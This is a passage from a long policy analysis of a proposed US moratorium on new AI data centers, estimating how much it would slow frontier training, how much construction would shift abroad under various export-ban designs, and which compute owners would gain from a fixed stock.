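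Amazon could raise the compute at its New Carlisle site from 0.8 million H100e to about 1.3 million, without any more power, by refitting it with chips as efficient as those at Abilene. New Carlisle's chips provide about 790 H100e per megawatt, while Abilene's provide about 1,240. The refit would be expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Reusing the building would therefore save only about a third of the price of a new site, and older halls might also need new cooling.

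Congress would have to define an upgrade carefully, because a law that treated everything on an existing campus as an upgrade could allow a fourfold expansion. Meta's Prometheus began in 2017 as a conventional data center and switched to frontier AI in early 2025. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes an increase from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. Meta seems to be behind that schedule, because Prometheus is not among the five largest sites in Epoch AI's November figures, and the fifth largest has only 473 MW.

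A freeze that exempted projects under way would allow the most growth in its first year or so. Epoch AI's data suit this version well because they include a planned site only once construction has started. In its June 2026 projections, the American sites total about 11 million H100e at the end of November 2026 and 26 million by April 2028, an increase of about 2.3x. If the stock kept tripling every year, it would grow about 4.5x over the same period.

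That estimate could be wrong in either direction. The projections include no capacity for five OpenAI Stargate sites, including one in New Mexico that Epoch AI now expects to reach 1,750 MW in 2028. But construction can fall behind schedule. In June, Epoch AI expected Prometheus and another site, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, to have about 1 million H100e each by mid-November. At the end of November, neither was among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 637,000 H100e. Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion account for about two-fifths of the projected increase, so a delay at either would noticeably reduce it.

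Exempting projects already under way would also reward companies for starting early. A developer could pour foundations at several sites while Congress debated, then finish building during the freeze. The exemption would probably run out in 2028 or a little later, after which total computing capacity would stop growing unless the law also allowed upgrades to existing data centers.

### From the national stock to a few laboratories

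A cap on total US compute would not immediately cap the compute available to frontier companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million. The five AI developers with the most compute, which also include xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably had less than half of the world total. The rest served smaller AI developers, cloud customers and products such as Instagram's feed recommendations.

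OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), so either could get more compute by outbidding another tenant. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor xAI. That gave Anthropic much more compute without increasing the national total.

This reserve would not last long at recent growth rates. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If the world's stock had been frozen at the end of 2025, one more fourfold increase would have given OpenAI between 40 and 60 percent of the total. Five laboratories trying to grow that fast would have exhausted the stock much sooner. A shortage would therefore probably limit frontier training within a year or two, though a company with enough money could delay its own shortage by outbidding others.

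### How much of a laboratory's compute goes into one run

The last step in the chain is the weakest, because the final training run of a released model uses a small part of a laboratory's compute. Laboratories also use compute to run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the final runs of released models made up 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The sample is small, and shares of spending differ somewhat from shares of computing operations, since chips tend to work more efficiently in a final run than in experiments.

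OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5, the largest model of that period, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and prices, that training would have cost roughly $400 million, or about 6 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending that year.

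If a laboratory's largest training run uses 5 percent of the compute it has available over a year, and the laboratory could raise that share to 50 percent, the run could become ten times larger without new chips. Both percentages are assumptions. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing by a factor of four to five a year, although Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025. A tenfold increase equals about 1.4 years of growth at 5x a year, or about 1.7 years at 4x.

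The 5 percent looks reasonable, but 50 percent is close to the most a laboratory could manage. A run that used half of a year's compute would occupy every chip for six months, or half of them for the whole year. If inference took 26 percent, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, raising the run's share from 5 to 50 percent would cut what was left for experiments and other work by about two-thirds, from 69 percent to 24 percent. A company with paying customers and many ideas to test might stop at 20 percent, which would make the run four times as large and cover only about ten months of growth.

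A ban on new data centers would not have made GPT-5 smaller, because a shortage of buildings did not limit its size. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, even though the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI could have afforded a larger run but probably didn't want to spend the extra time because of pressure from competitors.

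The table shows how long the largest run could keep growing at 5x a year under each version of the freeze. It assumes that the run's share can rise from 5 to 50 percent and that the laboratory keeps the same share of the American stock.

| Version of the freeze | Growth left in the US stock | How long the largest run could grow 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Strict halt with no chip upgrades | Almost none | 1.4 years |
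| No new buildings, but chip upgrades allowed | About 1.4x a year | 1.8 years |
| Projects under way exempt, no chip upgrades | About 2.3x by April 2028, then none | 1.9 years |

A law that both exempted projects under way and allowed upgrades would extend this to about 2.5 years. These figures are generous, since few companies would give half their compute to one model. But they leave out any compute the laboratory could rent from other users or from data centers abroad.

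### Runs that use more than one site

A training run can be split across several data centers, so the size of the largest data center does not limit the size of the largest run. Even if a run had to fit inside one data center, the largest would currently allow runs bigger than GPT-4.5's. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could repeat GPT-4.5's training run in about 15 days, even if the high estimate of that run's compute is correct.

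During training, groups of chips usually process different batches of data, calculate how the model's settings should change, and combine their results before moving on. Chips in one building can exchange these results very quickly. Between cities, signals take longer and cables carry less data, so chips may sit idle. Engineers can let each site do more work between exchanges, although the model may learn less from each operation. Spreading a training run across distant sites makes it less efficient but does not set a fixed limit on its size.

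Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus of the industry, and points to Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* suggested in 2025 that companies might spread frontier runs over several locations because it is hard to deliver enough power to one. A freeze would give them another reason to do so. OpenAI, for example, uses Abilene and shares Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Together the two sites have about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, 60 percent more than Colossus 2, but OpenAI could use all of them only if Microsoft gave up its own use of Atlanta.

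The bill might hinder this slightly. New networking equipment inside a data center could count as an upgrade, while a faster cable between two sites might not. Whatever the courts decided, companies could still use the links they had installed before the freeze.

### Training on machines that serve users

Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to separate training from the other work that data centers do. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Most of the work is producing the attempts, which is inference. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" and assume that chips run at a lower share of their peak speed during it than during the earlier stages of training.

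Because no attempt depends on the result of another, a laboratory can spread this work over many machines, including ones it normally uses to answer customers. Those machines could help train a new model at night, when fewer people use the product. Inference accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and under a freeze some of that capacity would become available for training.

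Inference capacity has also been growing faster than raw compute. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6x, so each unit of compute supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. H100e figures do not capture this gain because they count only peak arithmetic speed. A freeze that allowed chip upgrades could leave more room for reinforcement learning than the 1.4x growth in the table suggests.

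### What better algorithms would add

Researchers combine the gains from more compute and better methods into one measure, effective compute, which is the amount of compute older methods would need to reach the same performance.

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. If a freeze holds the physical compute in those runs constant, effective compute still grows 3x a year. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as the same distance, this is about 40 percent of the former pace (log 3 divided by log 15). This scale is appropriate because models have tended to improve by similar amounts each time developers multiply compute by the same factor.

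Estimates of algorithmic progress vary, and the faster the progress, the less effective a freeze would be. If efficiency grows 6x a year, effective compute normally grows 30x a year, but would grow only 6x with physical compute fixed. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 53 percent of the normal pace. Allowing chip upgrades would raise this figure to about 63 percent, and the figure for the lower estimate of algorithmic progress to about 53 percent, if the largest training runs grew in line with the total stock of compute.

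A year at 40 percent of the normal pace would leave developers about seven months behind where they would otherwise have been, and a year at 53 percent would leave them a little under six months behind. Some critics in the AI safety field have guessed that a year without construction would delay the most capable models by only a few months. That guess is somewhat low if training runs stop growing immediately, but it could easily be right for a laboratory that used its spare compute to keep its runs growing.

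The calculation assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same speed, which is doubtful. OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests that about nine-tenths of its research and development compute went to work other than final training runs, much of it to finding out which ideas work. Some methods work well on a small model but fail on a large one, so researchers have to test them at scale. A fixed stock of compute would limit how many large tests they could run. If that halved the pace of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would grow about 1.7x a year instead of 3x. Effective compute would then advance at only 20 percent of its former pace, and a one-year freeze would delay it by almost ten months.

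The slowdown might be milder, for several reasons. As efficiency improves, researchers need less compute to run experiments of the same size as before. They would also choose experiments more carefully if they could no longer count on more chips. AI is giving them more help, too. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. But those agents run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, and a freeze would make the two compete for data center space.

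The two ways of coping also conflict, because chips moved to the largest training run are no longer available for the experiments that contribute to algorithmic progress. A laboratory that moved its largest run from 5 to 50 percent of its compute would lose about two-thirds of its capacity for experiments. Adding the 1.4 years from reallocation to a full 3x a year of algorithmic progress would therefore count some of the same chips twice.

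### A ceiling that reaches training late

The strict version would cap total American compute from its first day. If Congress allowed upgrades or exempted projects under way, the freeze would slow growth instead, and the exemption would delay most of the slowdown until about 2028. No version would limit the compute used in a single training run, so a laboratory could legally use all its chips to train one model.

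Customers and researchers would probably notice the shortage before it affected the largest models. Even without a freeze, the price of an hour on an AI chip has risen by about 30 percent this year, according to Epoch AI. To protect its next flagship model, a company could raise prices, limit how much each customer used or cancel some experiments. A one-year freeze could therefore end before the largest training run had fallen behind its trend, and growth could then speed up once building resumed.

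A three-year freeze would be much harder to avoid. Even in the most permissive case, with both exemptions and upgrades, the company could keep its largest run on a 5x trend for only about 2.5 years, and by then it would have used up its spare capacity. Supporters who want to slow frontier training therefore need a long freeze, and a bill with no end date would serve them better than the one-year pauses some states and towns have adopted.

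The trend may not last that long, however. Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories to take up much of the world's remaining compute within a few years. After that, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. If compute growth slows for this reason, part of the slowdown during a long freeze would have happened anyway.

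## Would the data centers be built abroad instead?

A shortage of American compute would slow AI worldwide only if companies did not build the missing capacity abroad. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge argues in Asterisk that a moratorium would send construction to countries with weaker environmental standards, and that the United States would lose the influence it has over data centers on its own soil. Economists call this kind of relocation "leakage."

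### Measuring leakage

The leakage rate compares what companies build abroad because of a freeze with what the freeze blocks at home:

leakage rate = extra capacity built abroad ÷ US capacity blocked

A new data center in Abu Dhabi counts as "extra" only if nobody would have built it without the freeze, so plans that already existed do not count, however large.

The table gives an example in which a freeze blocks 10 GW of American data centers. The last two columns compare the replacement sites' emissions with what the blocked data centers would have emitted.

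| Leakage rate | Built abroad | Lost to the world | Emissions, if foreign power is as dirty as American | Emissions, if foreign power is twice as dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 GW | 8 GW | 80% lower | 60% lower |
| 50% | 5 GW | 5 GW | 50% lower | Unchanged |
| 80% | 8 GW | 2 GW | 20% lower | 60% higher |

The third column matters most to someone who wants to slow AI, because a chip does the same work wherever it sits. If 20 percent of the blocked capacity is built abroad, the freeze keeps most of its effect. If 80 percent is, the world ends up with only 2 GW less, about the combined capacity of the New Carlisle and Colossus 2 sites today. American officials would also find it harder to inspect the 8 GW built abroad. This is less of a problem if an American company owns the foreign site, since Congress can still regulate the company.

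The effect on emissions depends on the foreign power supply as well as the leakage rate. Many new American sites run on gas, and a coal plant emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide as a modern gas plant for the same electricity, so the last column approximates a move from gas to coal. In that case, a freeze would increase emissions if the leakage rate were above 50 percent. If the data centers moved to a country with spare hydropower, emissions would fall sharply even at 80 percent leakage. Residents who object to noise or higher bills would get relief from all 10 GW whatever the leakage rate, because those effects are local.

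Delays in building abroad also reduce leakage during a freeze. Suppose a four-year freeze blocks 10 GW that would have opened on its first day, and companies open 8 GW abroad two years later. The foreign sites would provide 16 gigawatt-years of use during the freeze, compared with 40 from the blocked sites. The leakage rate is then 80 percent by capacity but 40 percent by use over the four years, and a campaigner who wants time for safety research or legislation would care more about the second figure.

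### Singapore's pause and the boom in Johor

Singapore is Purser's main example. Its Economic Development Board (EDB) says a "temporary pause" in data center growth began in 2019, when the government told the industry about it. The government was concerned about land, water and electricity. Gan's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) says the country had more than 70 data centers in 2021, and Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) puts the power available to their computers at about 1,000 MW.

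The pause ended in January 2022 (DatacenterDynamics, *Singapore lifts data center moratorium but sets conditions*), but the government replaced it with rationing. It invited applications for a pilot round that July (IMDA, *Launch of pilot Data Centre Call for Application*, 2022). Four winners shared 80 MW, and officials later promised at least 300 MW more (DC Byte, *Market Spotlight SIJORI*, 2025). A second round, for at least 200 MW, opened only in December 2025. *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres* (Caillavet, 2025) describes the terms. After the government provisionally awarded 200 MW, Singapore still had only 25 MW under construction (The Independent Singapore, *Singapore’s limited data centre capacity could drive more demand to Johor*). Including the three-year pause, the restriction has in practice lasted about seven years.

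Meanwhile, the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, became a regional hub. It had 10 MW at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. By January 2025 it had nearly 400 MW in operation, compared with Singapore's 1,072 MW, according to the research firm DC Byte (2025). White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?* says Johor's operating capacity grew by an average of 145 percent a year from 2019 to 2024 and that Singapore's moratorium redirected projects there. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from the moratorium at $35 billion.

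Turning this into a leakage rate requires a guess about how much more Singapore would have built without the pause and the rationing. A guess of 500 MW by the end of 2024 assumes growth of about 100 MW a year. On that assumption, the leakage rate was about 80 percent if all of Johor's capacity was there because of Singapore's restrictions, and 40 percent if only half was.

Later figures make it unlikely that Johor's growth was mostly leakage. The property consultancy JLL, quoted by AsiaOne, estimates that capacity already planned or under construction will bring Johor to 7,000 MW, eight times its present level. That is nearly seven times Singapore's total capacity, and Singapore would never have found the land or power for it. Cheap land and worldwide demand for AI would have brought many of those projects to Johor anyway.

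Some of Johor's growth was probably leakage from American export controls rather than from Singapore's pause, and the two are difficult to separate. After the United States tightened its chip controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that much of Malaysia's new capacity was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

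### Dublin and Amsterdam

Ireland restricted data centers through grid connections rather than a construction ban. In November 2021, its energy regulator told the grid companies to assess data center applications on criteria including whether the local grid was short of capacity and whether the site could generate its own power. The grid operator EirGrid then signaled that it did not expect to offer new connections around Dublin, where most Irish data centers are, until about 2028.

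Data centers' electricity use still kept rising. Their share of Ireland's metered electricity went from 14 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2023, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Companies that already had connection agreements continued to fill their sites. Dublin is therefore better evidence about the effect of exemptions than about whether restrictions push data centers abroad. It fits the earlier finding that a US freeze that exempted projects already under way would do little in its first year or so.

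Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centers in July 2019. The halt lasted a year, after which Amsterdam allowed limited growth in designated areas. In February 2022, the Dutch government imposed a nine-month national pause on sites of more than 10 hectares and 70 MW, but exempted two places in the north that already had such sites. A company could therefore build smaller, move north or leave the country, and only leaving the country counts as leakage here.

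### Why these cases are a poor guide to a US freeze

All of these places were small compared with the market around them. A company that could not build in Singapore had to find a few tens of megawatts nearby. The United States has roughly 72 percent of the world's AI compute, and blocking 10 GW there would displace ten times Singapore's entire 2021 capacity.

Other countries can add only so much data center capacity at short notice, so the leakage rate (the share of blocked capacity that is built abroad instead) should fall as the freeze blocks more. If they could open 2 GW beyond their existing plans within two years, they would replace 20 percent of a blocked 10 GW but only 7 percent of a blocked 30 GW. A leakage rate estimated from one city's freeze will therefore usually be too high for a national freeze.

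It might also be too low. Johor appealed to companies partly because it was close enough to serve Singapore's banks and businesses without noticeable delay. Training a model does not require nearby customers, so AI companies can look much farther away for sites. They also have more money than most builders, and a freeze with no end date would justify spending it on a long search for power.

Developers' moves within the United States are also weak evidence of how often they would move abroad. Understanding AI describes a developer that withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, and proposed a similar project about a hundred miles north. A national freeze would rule out the second site as well, and moving to another continent costs much more than moving to another county.

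The largest difference between a US moratorium and Singapore's is that the United States can decide whether most of the world's advanced chips go to countries that want to host the data centers it blocks. Singapore had no say in whether Nvidia sold chips to Johor.

### Places that could take the building

The Gulf has some of the most ambitious plans. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with a 1 GW first phase, in May 2025. That phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project of OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and other partners. It is the clearest example of an American AI company building abroad while still free to build at home. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the first 200 MW is almost finished. If that portion opens on schedule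 this year, it will have taken about a year and a half from the announcement, as fast as many American sites.

Power for the rest would have to come from new plants. The United Arab Emirates used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that the full campus would raise that by a quarter. The country is building a solar and battery project that should deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centers. State-backed companies plan the plants, the power lines and much of the demand together, whereas a developer in the United States may wait years for a grid connection. That coordination would help the Emirates respond to a US moratorium, but the 2 GW from these two projects is well short of what the existing campus plan needs.

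The war that began in February has made the Gulf a riskier place to build. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials now expect to spread the remaining 4 GW over several sites and are considering air defenses and underground halls. G42 says the work is going to plan. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* says that using several sites lengthens construction, raises costs and makes large training runs less efficient. It also mentions a pause in the Stargate project in Britain over energy problems, so war is not the only obstacle to building abroad.

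The region's other projects are smaller. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026) reports that the telecom company du plans a site of up to 1 GW in Dubai over five years and is building another with Microsoft as its main tenant. Purser cites a projection that data center capacity across the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. Even if a freeze doubled that growth, the extra 2.3 GW would replace less than a quarter of 10 GW blocked in the US.

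Malaysia has more under construction. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI需求强劲 柔佛成马国数据中心龙头*, a Chinese-language news report, cites the research firm BMI's figures of 926 MW in operation, 2.0 GW under construction and 3.1 GW planned. NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* reports that JLL counted a little more and expected the operating total to reach about 2,100 MW by the end of 2026. American companies could try to take over some of these projects, but that would displace another customer and add nothing to the world's capacity.

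Finding power for more data centers in Malaysia would be difficult. BMI says grid bottlenecks and new tariffs on users above 100 MW are already leading some developers to consider Thailand and Vietnam. The government projects that data centers will take about 31 percent of Malaysia's electricity by 2035 (*27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia*, 2026). Residents of Johor held the country's first protests against a data center this year, and the state has banned two types of site that use extremely large amounts of water. In Selangor, a dispute with neighbors put one project on hold. Southeast Asia as a whole has 6 GW of capacity in the pipeline, about four times what it now runs (Stan, *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*, 2026). The credit rating agency Fitch warns that much of what companies have announced in the Asia-Pacific region is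 still only planned.

Canada and the Nordic countries would be the best locations for the climate. They get most of their electricity from hydropower, nuclear plants and wind, and cold air makes cooling cheap. For more than a decade, Google has run a data center in Finland and Meta has run one in northern Sweden. But spare clean power is limited there too. Since 2023, Quebec has required government approval for new connections of 5 MW or more, and in 2025 Alberta's grid operator limited large new connections to a total of 1,200 MW until 2028. The climate benefit would also be smaller if data centers used hydropower that would otherwise have replaced a neighbor's gas-fired power.

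India has a far larger grid than Malaysia or the Emirates, and Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. But most Indian electricity comes from coal, so a large shift of data centers to India would produce results close to those in the worst column of the table.

None of these countries could quickly replace 10 GW alone, but several together might over five years or more. Construction abroad also runs late. JLL estimates that 57 percent of data center projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months last year, partly because of grid connections, equipment and local objections.

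A freeze would also leave many chips without an American buyer, and manufacturers would look for buyers abroad. Prices would probably fall, and foreign projects that could not get or afford chips before would become viable. Without an export ban, chip supply would therefore not limit how many data centers were built abroad instead, though electricity and construction still would.

### How the export ban would change the result

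The moratorium bill would stop shipments of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. This ban could be very effective in the short run, because Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips in the United States.

Most of Nvidia's chips never pass through the United States, because factories in Taiwan make them and companies elsewhere in Asia put them into servers. American law can still cover them through the foreign direct product rule, under which the Commerce Department claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that such a chip remains subject to the rule after being built into a foreign server. The bill takes its definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer from the existing export control statute, so Congress would not have to create a new legal framework.

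If the Commerce Department applied the ban strictly, leakage could be negative. The ban would stop companies from replacing American data centers abroad, and it would also stop foreign projects that would have gone ahead without a freeze. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 18 percent of the world's compute is outside the United States and China. If new capacity followed the same pattern, then for every 10 GW the freeze blocked at home, the ban would block another 2.5 GW in those countries. The leakage rate would be minus 25 percent, and 12.5 GW less would be built worldwide.

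That calculation assumes that no country qualifies for chips, so its result depends on the meaning of "comparable," which the bill does not define. The Commerce Department would have to decide, for instance, whether the European Union's AI law is close enough without a rule on union labor, and whether a country must ban data center subsidies or only limit them.

A generous definition could undo most of the ban even if only a few countries met it. If the department accepted just one country with plenty of power and quick permits, companies would take their projects there, and excluding the rest of the world would hardly matter until that country ran out of electricity. Some governments would change their laws to qualify. The Emirates have already agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States to get American chips, according to The Straits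 Times. Their current access without individual licenses lasts only until about April 2027, so the United States will have a chance to ask for more whether or not Congress passes the bill.

The ban would also apply to allies whose help the United States would need to enforce it. Taiwan manufactures the most advanced processors, South Korea makes much of the high-bandwidth memory, and the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Unless they had comparable laws, the bill would forbid the use of new American-designed chips in their AI data centers. They might comply for a while because their companies need American technology and customers. But they would have a strong reason to develop products without American parts, and little reason to help American officials find violations.

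Purser argues that, in the long run, sustained export controls push other countries to make chips more efficiently and build their own supply chains, as China has done. The ban would add to that pressure by giving Huawei a large group of foreign customers who could not buy from Nvidia. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A government that the United States had just cut off would be less likely to heed that warning.

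Huawei cannot fill much of the gap soon, because it makes few chips and China wants them. Rival chips would become important after several years. This is a problem for supporters who want to slow AI, because only a long ban would hold back the largest training runs, and the ban would become less effective the longer it lasted.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of Chinese compute. Those chips amount to around 3 percent of the world total, which is small compared with the American share of 72 percent. If smuggling kept the same proportion to American growth under a freeze, it would add about 4 percentage points to the leakage rate.

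But a near-worldwide ban would give smugglers many more customers, and the Commerce Department has struggled to police the ones they already have. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling to China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce did not put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026.

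Smuggling works best for moderate quantities. A trader can hide a few thousand chips behind a shell company, but a gigawatt site needs several hundred thousand, as well as a visible power supply and years of support from the manufacturer. Smuggled chips are therefore more likely to supply many small clusters than to replace a site like Abilene. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This would make diversion harder in Malaysia, where it has been a particular concern.

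### Renting chips in another country

A company can also use chips abroad without importing anything, by renting a data center's computers over the internet. It sends its data and program and gets back a trained model or an answer. For years the Commerce Department told cloud companies that export law did not cover this service, because nobody shipped the customer any hardware, software or technology.

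On November 16, 2026, the department released an interim rule that changes this for customers from China and about 20 other restricted countries. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the site will give such a customer more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, counted across linked sites, which is a tiny fraction of the computing power at a site like Colossus 2. The rule also covers chips already in place, so if a data center in Johor starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company next year, its operator needs permission for chips it bought long before. Operators that served such customers when the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a license.

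The Commerce Department expects suppliers to find out who the final customer is. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers intermediaries that train models for restricted companies, and that a supplier must presume a forbidden use if a data center will not provide information about its customers. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

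The rule might not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress to regulate rented computing. A court could take that as a sign that current law does not give the department this authority.

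The rule's treatment of American companies matters more for a US freeze than its treatment of Chinese ones. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports. If Congress halted construction at home without an export ban, Microsoft could still fill a new data center in Johor with Nvidia chips and rent it to OpenAI. The rule would address part of the worry about China by helping to keep the displaced compute away from Chinese developers, but it would do almost nothing to limit the growth of that compute.

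The moratorium bill's export ban would also stop American companies from sending chips to their own data centers abroad, because it applies to the destination country regardless of the owner. Microsoft, like a Malaysian company, would be unable to send the chips to Malaysia. But the ban covers only the movement of hardware, so American laboratories could keep renting chips that were already abroad. Based on Epoch AI's shares, the stock of chips outside the United States and China is about a quarter the size of the American stock. An American laboratory that outbid the current users of those chips would not add to the world's compute, but it could keep expanding its own training runs for longer than the leakage rate suggests.

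### Likely leakage rates

The rates below are judgment-based estimates for a freeze that blocks about 10 GW. They would be lower for a larger freeze.

| Policy | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze without an export ban | 10% to 30% | 40% to 70% |
| Freeze with a ban, "comparable" read loosely | 10% to 25% | 30% to 60% |
| Freeze with a ban, "comparable" read strictly | −20% to 0% | −10% to 30% |

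Without a ban, the two-year figure is low because new sites take time to build and the likely hosts are already short of power for their own plans. The figure then rises as companies with money and unused chips pay for new power plants abroad. Singapore's experience suggests that a nearby host with a willing government can grow very quickly, so the upper end is 70 percent rather than 50. It would be higher if the United States had as small a share of the market as Singapore did.

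A loosely applied ban would mainly delay foreign construction while governments changed their laws or negotiated. A strict one would reduce foreign construction below its present course for a few years, until smuggling and rival chips began to make up the difference. The five-year range is wide because the outcome depends on how quickly Huawei and others could expand and whether allies kept cooperating.

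A loose version of the export ban seems more likely than a strict one. A strict ban combined with a freeze would eliminate almost the whole market for new AI chips, and chipmakers would fight it harder than any export rule so far. The Commerce Department has already yielded to industry pressure on narrower questions. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, though none had shipped, Lau and colleagues report. Congress could make the strict version more likely by defining "comparable" in the bill to cover only laws on advanced AI and by listing the countries that qualify.

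## Who would gain from a fixed stock of computing power?

If a freeze worked, companies that already owned running AI chips would have computing capacity that nobody else could build. DevX's *A Nationwide Pause Would Empower Big Tech* argues that a national pause would therefore raise prices, put pressure on small companies and strengthen the largest ones. The economic reasoning is sound, but some of the largest AI companies own very little of the compute they use, and a freeze could hurt them badly.

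### How scarcity pays owners

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute. Company A owns 50, B owns 30 and C owns 20. Company D owns none and rents 20 units from A. The rent is $1 million a month per unit, which covers the owner's costs and a normal profit. Then demand doubles, and customers want 200 units at that rent.

Without a freeze, somebody builds another 100 units, and competition from the new sites keeps the rent near $1 million. If a freeze blocks those units, the rent rises until customers want only the existing 100. If doubling the rent halves demand, the rent settles at $2 million.

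| Company | Units | Monthly value at the old rent | Monthly value under the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (owner) | 50 | $50 million | $100 million |
| B (owner) | 30 | $30 million | $60 million |
| C (owner) | 20 | $20 million | $40 million |
| D (tenant of A) | 20, rented | Pays $20 million | Pays $40 million |

The three owners' capacity is worth $100 million more a month, although they have built nothing new. If D had planned to double in size along with the market, its 40 units would now cost $80 million, four times its old bill. The rent would rise even more if customers found it hard to do without compute. For example, if doubling the rent cut demand by only about 30 percent, the rent would have to quadruple.

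An owner that uses its own chips gains in a less visible way. If A runs an AI laboratory on 30 of its units, it collects no rent on them, but its laboratory's costs stay the same while D's have doubled. A could also refuse to renew D's lease at any price.

A long lease can reverse the result. If D had signed for ten years at $1 million, D would keep the gain on those 20 units and could perhaps sublet them for twice what it paid. The gain goes to whoever has the right to use finished capacity at the old price, usually the owner.

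### Who holds the capacity now

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The table's figure for Google comes from that source, and the figures for the other four are Epoch AI estimates reposted by longform.social. Each share is a portion of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had sold by then.

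| Owner | H100 equivalents | Share | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% | Cloud customers, its own AI laboratory, search and advertising |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% | Cloud customers, including OpenAI |
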